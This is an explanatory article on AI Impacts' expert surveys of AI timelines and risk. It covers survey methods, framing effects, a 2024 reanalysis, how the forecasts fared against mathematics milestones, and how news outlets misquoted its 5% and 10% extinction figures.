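# The influence of AI Impacts on AI timelines debates, media coverage and policy

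## What did AI Impacts measure, and what did it publish?

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how artificial intelligence may develop and what may follow from it. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2014. Its stated aim is "answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence", and much of its work concerns AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability. TIME's short profile *Katja Grace* names Grace as lead researcher and credits her with giving outsiders "some sense of how AI researchers are thinking about the future".

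That credit is for the surveys, the group's most cited work. AI Impacts has also estimated the computing power of the human brain and tracked the cost of computing, which together offer one way to guess when machines might match people. It has also searched the history of technology for cases where some measure of progress suddenly jumped far ahead of its earlier trend. If such jumps are common, forecasts that simply extend a trend deserve less trust. Grace and three colleagues published the main collection of cases in 2021 as *Discontinuous progress investigation*.

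### How the survey works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, whose population was everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2022 wave went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 the group added three conferences and a journal.

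Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 procedure in most detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. They counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 95% of respondents reached the end. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team offered $50 to one pilot group of 1,003 people and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then made everyone the same offer. The grant-makers Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research.

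No respondent sees the whole survey. To fit more questions in, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which is why a survey of 2,778 people can report only 655 answers to a question. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Grace complains that critics have mistaken these small numbers for evidence that many people skipped questions. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a regular question answered it. The 2022 survey did worse, with only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finishing it.

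A harder problem is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who decline a survey hold different views from those who answer. To reduce this bias, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also found that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected advanced AI sooner and rated it more dangerous, so their underrepresentation probably made the survey understate concern. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something like it was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so committed campaigners did not produce that figure. The 85% who never replied might still have answered differently,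 and Grace and her coauthors acknowledged the same uncertainty about the sample in their 2017 paper.

### What the questions asked

The most quoted question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This is a higher bar than in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The earlier survey's forecast dates ought therefore to be sooner.

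A separate group of respondents answers a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The definition again concerns feasibility rather than adoption, so it is enough that people could build such machines, whether or not any employer would use them.

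On risk, nearly everyone answers two questions. One assumes that HLMI will exist and asks respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other comes in three versions, and each person gets one:

- What probability do you put on "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? (Median 5%, mean 16.2% in 2023.)
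- The same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. (Median 10%, mean 19.4%.)
- The first version again, with "within the next 100 years" added. (Median 5%, mean 14.4%.)

The second version names a narrower cause than the first but drew a higher median. If respondents were reasoning carefully about probabilities, its median should have been lower, although different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A median of 5% means that half of the respondents answered 5% or more; the means are two or three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. In 2022, only 149 and 162 people answered the first two versions, compared with 1,321 and 661 a year later, and the medians were the same in both years. People have disputed how informative the figure is since newspapers began reporting it.

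| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Median for "extremely bad" outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The dates come from the latest publication, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2024 preprint. Older texts differ by a year or two without being wrong. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

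### Why one survey gives several dates

The 2023 survey gives two dates for when machines will outdo people, and anyone quoting it can choose either: 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap between the two has been more than sixty years in every published wave, even though the questions look nearly equivalent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI.

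Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume undisturbed scientific progress. The FAOL question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. In the preprint, they add, based on testing the questions, that some people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite the instruction. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations.

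Each question is also asked in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and are asked in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half get fixed years and are asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, but the median respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent in the second gave only 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. This is a large framing effect, a change in answers that comes from wording the same question differently. After processing, the 50% date was 17 years away, in 2040, for fixed probabilities and 34 years away, in 2057, for fixed years. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts, so the team weights them equally, which gives 2047.

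The processing matters too. Each respondent supplies three points, each a year with a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to them, a gamma distribution, which gives that person's probability F<sub>i</sub>(t) that HLMI will have arrived by year t. They then average the n curves at every year:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)]

This average is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date, 2047, is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It is neither the middle respondent's date nor a date on which researchers agree. The same curve reaches 10% in 2027, and the FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037. With the two curves' 50% dates, that makes four years that can be quoted accurately.

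Comparing survey waves is safer than quoting one, since the questions hardly changed. The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023, even the question framing that produced the longer estimate gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both framings combined in 2022. The wider pool of invitees does not seem to explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. The date for FAOL was less consistent, moving 28 years later between the first two waves and then 48 years earlier by the third.

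### The 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalysed the 2023 data. It treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers with equal weight. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

He also took the median of the individual curves, where earlier analyses had taken the mean. The difference is largest for FAOL, because many respondents are close to 0% for the years around 2080 to 2100 and many others are close to 100%. Both groups strongly affect the mean, and under the old method the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski nevertheless describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He was more confident about replacing the gamma distribution, though this barely changed the combined results.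 That distribution has only two parameters, so it cannot pass through three arbitrary points. In one bad case, a respondent had given 90% for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

The innovation Adamczewski trusted most was showing how much respondents disagree. Earlier charts drew a narrow band around the average curve. The band showed how precisely the survey had estimated the average, but readers could mistake it for agreement among respondents. He instead shaded the range covering the middle half of respondents, which for automation by 2048 runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

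The 2073 date is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, so it should not be treated as the corrected answer. Merging the sets removes the choice of which to cite, and there is some sign that people had been choosing. Adamczewski checked the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI and one gave both, a lopsided result from a tiny sample. He advises dropping the single year and saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

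### Publication, and the record of citations

The 2016 survey appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. AI Impacts published the 2022 results on its own site, in a post that Grace has since described as terse. The same journal published them in October 2025, together with the 2023 results. Anyone who cited the 2022 figures in 2023 was therefore relying on a web page that had not been peer reviewed.

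No results from the 2024 wave had come to light by early December 2026. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but in May 2026 AI Impacts' blog had nothing newer than that post. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, gives the series' dates for HLMI as 2060 and 2047. The newest ESPAI figures in circulation therefore reflect researchers' views in October 2023.

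The main record of who has used this work is a list of citations that AI Impacts (2016) keeps itself. Of its 69 entries, a few of which are repeats, 48 concern the surveys. Five concern computing power and the brain, including a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy on how much computation it takes to match a brain. One concerns sudden jumps, a 2016 magazine blog post that predates the main study by five years. The group calls the list "non-exhaustive" and last updated it on 25 January 2024, the month the preprint on the 2023 survey appeared. Its only entries on that survey are nine news items. The other running record is Grace's own media page, which has the same drawback as the list, since both are compiled by those they cite.

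## Has AI Impacts changed how researchers argue about timelines?

The first people to use AI Impacts' work were already arguing about AI timelines. The earliest timelines entries on the citation list that AI Impacts keeps are a paper by Miles Brundage on modelling AI progress, a post on a personal blog, and two reviews that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy. One review covers what is known about AI timelines, and the other covers what past AI forecasts can teach. The list dates both to 2015, so neither could have drawn on ESPAI, which Grace first ran in 2016. At that stage AI Impacts offered a collection of other people's surveys and predictions, which was modest but useful to a funder deciding how much to spend on AI risk.

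Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, also for Open Philanthropy, used one of the group's estimates. Carlsmith compared several ways of working out how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. One is to estimate how much signalling goes on between the parts of a brain, do the same for a supercomputer, and infer the brain's computing power from the ratio. AI Impacts had made an estimate of this kind, which IEEE Spectrum reported in 2016 under a headline putting the brain 30 times ahead of the best supercomputers. Carlsmith discussed it but relied much more on other methods, and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not enough. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, then used Carlsmith's work in a forecast that shaped the timelines debate for several years. AI Impacts' estimate therefore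 contributed indirectly to that forecast, but the forecast would have looked much the same without it.

### Sudden jumps

A predicted date for advanced AI doesn't specify whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly, and people who expect a sudden arrival also expect little warning. AI Impacts' studies of past technologies offer relevant evidence. Grace and three colleagues examined 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They found ten events, including nuclear weapons, that were robustly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

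People who expect abrupt progress can cite these counts to show that century-sized jumps happen, and skeptics can reply that ten is few given how much technology there has been. Ten events in 38 trends is not a reliable base rate, though, because AI Impacts had offered bounties for examples, so the collection probably leans toward technologies where somebody already suspected a jump.

These studies have had little traceable influence, as their single entry on the group's citation list suggests. The 2023 survey paper by Grace and colleagues cites the main study as an example of "reasoning about reference classes of similar events", but this is a self-citation by the group. The clearest link to the present debate is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-authored the study and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year.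 It would be a stretch to credit the historical study with that scenario.

The survey bears more directly on abruptness. Respondents gave a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. They gave a median 10% chance of AI that is vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI. All three medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of HLMI changed a great deal.

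### How the survey became the reference point

The survey had much more influence than the historical studies. Describing what AI researchers expect requires a large sample and, preferably, answers to the same question over several years, and few other projects have both. Other surveys gave similar answers early on, which made the result seem reliable. In 2017, Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to roboticists and other AI specialists, and their median dates were 2065 and 2061 respectively, close to the 2016 survey's median.

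For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted people who had answered the first survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on. Their survey, run in late 2019, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, an easier condition than the first survey's HLMI. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. Newly contacted researchers held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents, while forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. The similarity makes it unlikely that the 2016 result was a fluke of who happened to reply, but it doesn't show whether the respondents were right.

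More recent recognition comes from economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes a research field it calls capability forecasting and gives two examples: Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock worked on both LEAP and the working paper, so only the citation of the preprint is independent recognition.

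That passage treats the survey as an example of a method. For their own study, Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public how likely each was. Like Grace, they told people to think about capabilities and not adoption. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. They also found that economists disagree about long-run growth and employment mainly because they have different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. If that is right, a better survey of timelines would resolve little of their disagreement about the economy.

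### What LEAP does differently

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in 2025, and its design differs from ESPAI's in almost every way. AI Impacts invites thousands of authors and surveys each of them once per wave. According to Murphy and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys a chosen panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month. It also asks many of the same questions of the public and of superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. Many of the questions resolve within a year or two, so the institute can find out which individuals were right. It can also track how each person's views change, and ESPAI was not built to do either.

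The best comparison for timelines is the April and May 2026 wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

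LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it can't be compared directly with ESPAI's 2047. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% on the conditional curve. This is halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or about 2057. (The estimate is rough, since medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.) The LEAP experts of 2026 therefore gave a date about ten years later than the ESPAI respondents of 2023. One would expect LEAP's date to be earlier, because its definition is easier to meet: it ignores physical work and lets the machine cost more than the worker. Part of the difference may come from having to predict when other panelists will be convinced, and part from who is on the panel.

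ESPAI's framing effects are large, but LEAP's newer design has also had trouble with wording. The institute revised the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the report behind it after readers pointed out an error involving a question of this same indirect kind, which asked people to forecast a later judgment rather than the event itself.

### Evidence that does not come from surveys

Much of the argument about timelines has meanwhile moved to things people can measure. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers can extrapolate the trend without asking for anyone's opinion. LEAP also asks experts to forecast time horizons. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon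 to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Nobody has counted what share of the debate rests on each kind of evidence, but two recent scorecards give some indication. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They treat this comparison as a way of forecasting timelines in its own right. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded forecasts against mathematics and coding benchmarks, METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Todd cites AI Impacts for what researchers had expected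 of AI in mathematics. A forecast from the group was news among people who follow timelines in 2017, but by 2026 it was more often used as a record of past opinion for measuring how fast AI had progressed.

### How well have the forecasts held up?

In 2017, Grace and colleagues defended their survey partly by saying that respondents expected 20 of 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, so it would soon be possible to check how reliable the experts were. Those ten years have now passed. The table lists two milestones from the first wave and three from the 2023 wave, with the year by which the aggregate forecast gave each a 50% chance of being reached.

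| Milestone | Wave | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless trucks began hauling freight on a Texas highway route in 2025; the whole job is not yet automatable |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2023 | Within ten years | An AI model beat the top human score on a past paper in 2025 |
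| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Largely done in 2026 |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

The essay milestone came about three years earlier than the respondents forecast, which is decent accuracy for a ten-year prediction made before modern language models existed. Their truck forecast could still turn out about right, but they were badly wrong about mathematics.

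The 2023 list does include a famous open problem. AI would be given a list of long-standing problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and have to solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Respondents' aggregate forecast was that AI could solve such a problem in 27 years, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks.

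On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found together with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. The announcement came 24 years before the survey's date, but the proof may not count under the survey's wording because it involved a good deal of human input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving to one that seemed to suit a pair of ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

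An earlier result fits AI Impacts' wording much better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof, produced by an internal system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company had given its model all six remaining Millennium problems, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports, and up to 10,000 copies of the agent worked for about 88 hours. AI Impacts described almost exactly this task, in which a machine is given a list of problems and solves one. Human input is disputed here too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped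 improve its models.

The proof came on 8 September 2026, just under three years after a survey whose respondents had forecast 27 years. The real error is probably larger, because they were forecasting when the task would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI may have reached the milestone in 2025.

Respondents also did not correct themselves as the date approached. The December 2024 results, published in a report on AI Impacts' website that Todd cites, give a date of about 2054 for the same kind of problem, slightly later than before. Another answer from 2023 supports the same conclusion. When Grace's team asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers.

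In fairness, a 50% date allows for a milestone arriving sooner, and the mathematics milestones are closely related, so the three misses are not independent. Other forecasters also expected slower progress. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

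### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

Critics have long objected that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, say that their respondents have no unusual forecasting skill as far as they know, and count the wide disagreement and the framing effects as signs of inaccuracy. Their first survey also gives some reason to doubt that expertise drove the answers. Seniority and citation counts did not predict when a respondent expected HLMI, but the region where they took their first degree did. Respondents who took it in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

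They give three reasons to trust researchers' forecasts. The first is that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. The second is that progress in many fields of research is fairly regular over long periods, even when single breakthroughs are not. The third is that the average of many noisy guesses is often much better than a typical guess. The mathematics results most weaken the third reason, because averaging cancels errors in different directions and most people here erred in the same direction. A larger sample would have made the average more precise without correcting that error.

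The critics have no better group to survey. In Todd's scoring of the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also shows experts underestimating progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted 14% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute wrote up the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. Todd's scoring is one person's judgment on measures he chose himself, and he notes that forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Even so, these results don't support the idea that AI Impacts would have got more accurate dates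 by surveying professional forecasters.

A different complaint is that the dates would be of little use even if they were accurate. When AI Impacts cross-posted its summary of the 2023 results to the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI or FAOL, so forecasts of either are little help in judging how close the danger is. The argument is sound, because HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including wiring a house, and a system would not need all those skills to be dangerous. Being superhuman at a few things, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research, might be enough.

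The survey contains a partial answer, because Grace and colleagues did not rely on those two dates alone. They also asked about narrow tasks, including finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software and carrying out a machine-learning study from start to finish. They asked which traits AI systems would have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one of eleven that the median respondent rated below an even chance. One of their extinction questions sets a limit of 100 years and does not mention HLMI. They did not ask when AI will first be able to cause a catastrophe, which is the date the commenter wanted. People who quote only 2047 as a measure of how long the world has to prepare are making the mistake the commenter describes.

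### What funders and peers thought it was worth

Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts' work and has also employed or funded people who used it. Muehlhauser and Carlsmith worked there when they used AI Impacts' research. Open Philanthropy also funded the 2023 survey, which acknowledges help from Carlsmith and Cotra, and the Chicago Fed working paper that names the survey as a leading example of its kind. Muehlhauser's interest in AI Impacts predates Open Philanthropy's first grant to the group in 2016. This counts in AI Impacts' favor, because someone found the work useful before paying for more. The later cases are harder to interpret. When a funder's staff advise on a survey and its grantees cite it, the citations show that one well-connected community values the work, but they are weak evidence of influence beyond that community. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported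 the research, gives to many of the same AI safety groups.

Peers other than grant-makers also took the group seriously. For several years up to 2021, a reviewer writing as Larks published an annual comparison of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum, and covered AI Impacts alongside much larger organizations. Those reviews were for people deciding where to donate, so they help show whether the group deserved support but provide almost no evidence of whether it had changed anyone's timelines. Grace made a personal and openly tentative case for the work in *Why work at AI Impacts?* (AI Impacts, 2022), a post on the group's blog whose subtitle describes it as "a hand-wavy account".

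## How have the press and public reference sites reported its survey figures?

Many people who have never read an AI Impacts survey have seen a number from one in a headline, and each wave of coverage featured a different number. In 2017 it was 45 years, the estimated time until machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at everything. In 2023 it was a 10% chance of human extinction, and in January 2024 it was a 5% chance. The numbers differed because journalists picked a different survey question each time. The median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance in every published survey, though someone who saw all three headlines could easily conclude that researchers had become alarmed after 2017 and then calmed down.

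### The dates

According to Grace's media page, Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research papers, recorded 137 news stories about the 2017 paper and ranked it the 16th most discussed paper that year. Vox put Grace on its Future Perfect 50 in 2023, and TIME put her on its AI list in 2024. These are all measures of attention, and the story count doesn't distinguish careful stories from garbled ones.

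Some stories misreported the survey's results. Grace and colleagues had reported forecasts of about 45 years for machines to do every task and about 120 years for every job. The Register's headline correctly used the 120-year figure for jobs. TechRepublic's headline gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans "in every job in 45 years", which applied the figure for tasks to jobs and was therefore more than seventy years too early. ZDNet reported that truck drivers would be "out of jobs by 2027", although respondents had forecast when a machine could do the work, not when employers would use one.

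None of the English headlines on Grace's list for that survey mentions extinction, even though respondents had already given extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. This is probably because the paper's abstract, as AI Impacts points out, was entirely about timelines.

Our World in Data, a reference site that publishes charts on global problems, handled the dates with more care. Its founder, Max Roser, wrote a 2023 article on experts' AI timelines, which AI Impacts lists among the citations of its 2022 survey. Roser plotted individual experts' answers to show how far apart they were, and set them beside earlier surveys and other forecasts. He concluded that there was no consensus but that many experts expected human-level AI within a century. This is close to what Adamczewski later recommended. However, the surveys in such a comparison define human-level AI differently. AI Impacts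 warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of the data from Zhang and Dreksler's survey is not directly comparable with its own for this reason.

### How the 10% figure spread

The 10% figure is the median answer to a 2022 AI Impacts question about the chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Of the 162 people who answered, 81 gave 10% or more. The median was 5% for the broader question about AI advances in general.

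Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called it weird that the narrower question got the higher figure, but suggested this might mean little, partly because the median was near the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a handful of respondents could have moved the median from one to the other.

In his New York Times column *This Changes Everything*, Ezra Klein (2023) quoted the question in full and gave the median correctly. Two sentences later, he asked readers whether they would work on a technology with a 10% chance of "wiping out humanity", which left out the question's reference to disempowerment. The column also never mentioned that the survey's broader question had produced a median half as high.

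Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, changed the survey's finding more than Klein did. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. Their essay ran in the same newspaper twelve days after Klein's column and opened with an airplane that half of its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. They attributed the 10% to a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". That number covered everyone who took the survey, and the respondents were people who had published conference papers, whether or not they worked for such companies. The essay kept disempowerment, in parentheses, but dropped the inability to control AI and gave the cause as "future A.I. systems". It therefore combined the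 wording of the broader question with the answer to the narrower one.

The figure on NBC Nightly News had a different source from those in the earlier reports. According to *Video Link*, a transcript posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presenter Lester Holt said that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, on which 48% gave at least 10% to the worst. With 559 answers, it was the best-supported of these versions, although Holt left out that the question assumes HLMI will exist. Raskin then repeated the airplane comparison, this time saying the crash would "kill everyone".

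Harris and Raskin also gave a widely shared talk, *The AI Dilemma*. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying that "50 percent of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". This version includes the cause again but leaves out disempowerment, and it presents half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers.

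| Version | Who held the view | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey question | Half of 162 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control AI |
| Klein | "A.I. experts" (median) | Quoted in full, then "wiping out humanity" | Quoted in full |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems |
| NBC Nightly News | "Nearly half" of researchers surveyed | "Extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | AI |
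| *The AI Dilemma* | "50 percent of AI researchers" | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |

Fact-checkers soon objected. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people. She asked for corrections from The New York Times and from TIME, which had published a similar sentence by the physicist Max Tegmark. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, added that the campaigners had chosen the question with the higher figure. He also noted that 110 people had put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more, while 50 had said the same of an extremely bad one.

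They were right about "over 700" and about the selective choice of question, but their main argument was weaker than it sounded. Sundin divided 162 by the 4,271 people invited and called the result a 4% response rate. Most of those people never saw the question, because AI Impacts had assigned it to a random subset, so the 4% doesn't measure willingness to answer. The small subset does increase sampling error. With 162 answers split evenly, the margin is about eight percentage points either way, so the true share among people who would take such a survey was probably between 42% and 58%.

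In its October 2025 reply to critics, AI Impacts points out that 97% of respondents in 2023 answered some version of one kind of extinction question, and 95% answered some version of the other. The 2023 samples were also larger. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10%, according to preprint figures quoted by IFLScience. "Half of the AI researchers surveyed" is therefore a fair description of the result for one question, at the top of that range.

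### One figure, several headlines

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, most headlines used the median for the broader question. New Scientist reported a 5% chance of AI "causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". By adding "only", Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) turned the warning into a reassurance. IT Brew (2024) joked about the ambiguity, opening with "Phew" and then asking whether 5% was good or bad. Vox and TIME led with the disagreement, in headlines that were less striking but told readers more about the results. Vox's described thousands of experts as "torn", and TIME's said that when AI might outsmart people "depends who you ask".

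Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, but a bare "5% chance" also sounds like a measurement of the risk itself. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported this finding correctly, and repeated Grace's remark to New Scientist that a general belief in some real risk was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". It then said that researchers expected AI to have an even chance of beating people at all 39 tasks in the survey by 2047. However, 2047 was the date for HLMI, and respondents had put one of the 39 tasks, solving a famous mathematics problem, at 2050.

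Other outlets made mistakes that a glance at the questions would have prevented:

- Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The version about control had a median of 10%, so this is the error in Harari's essay the other way round.
- The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* said that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. The 48% applied only to respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.
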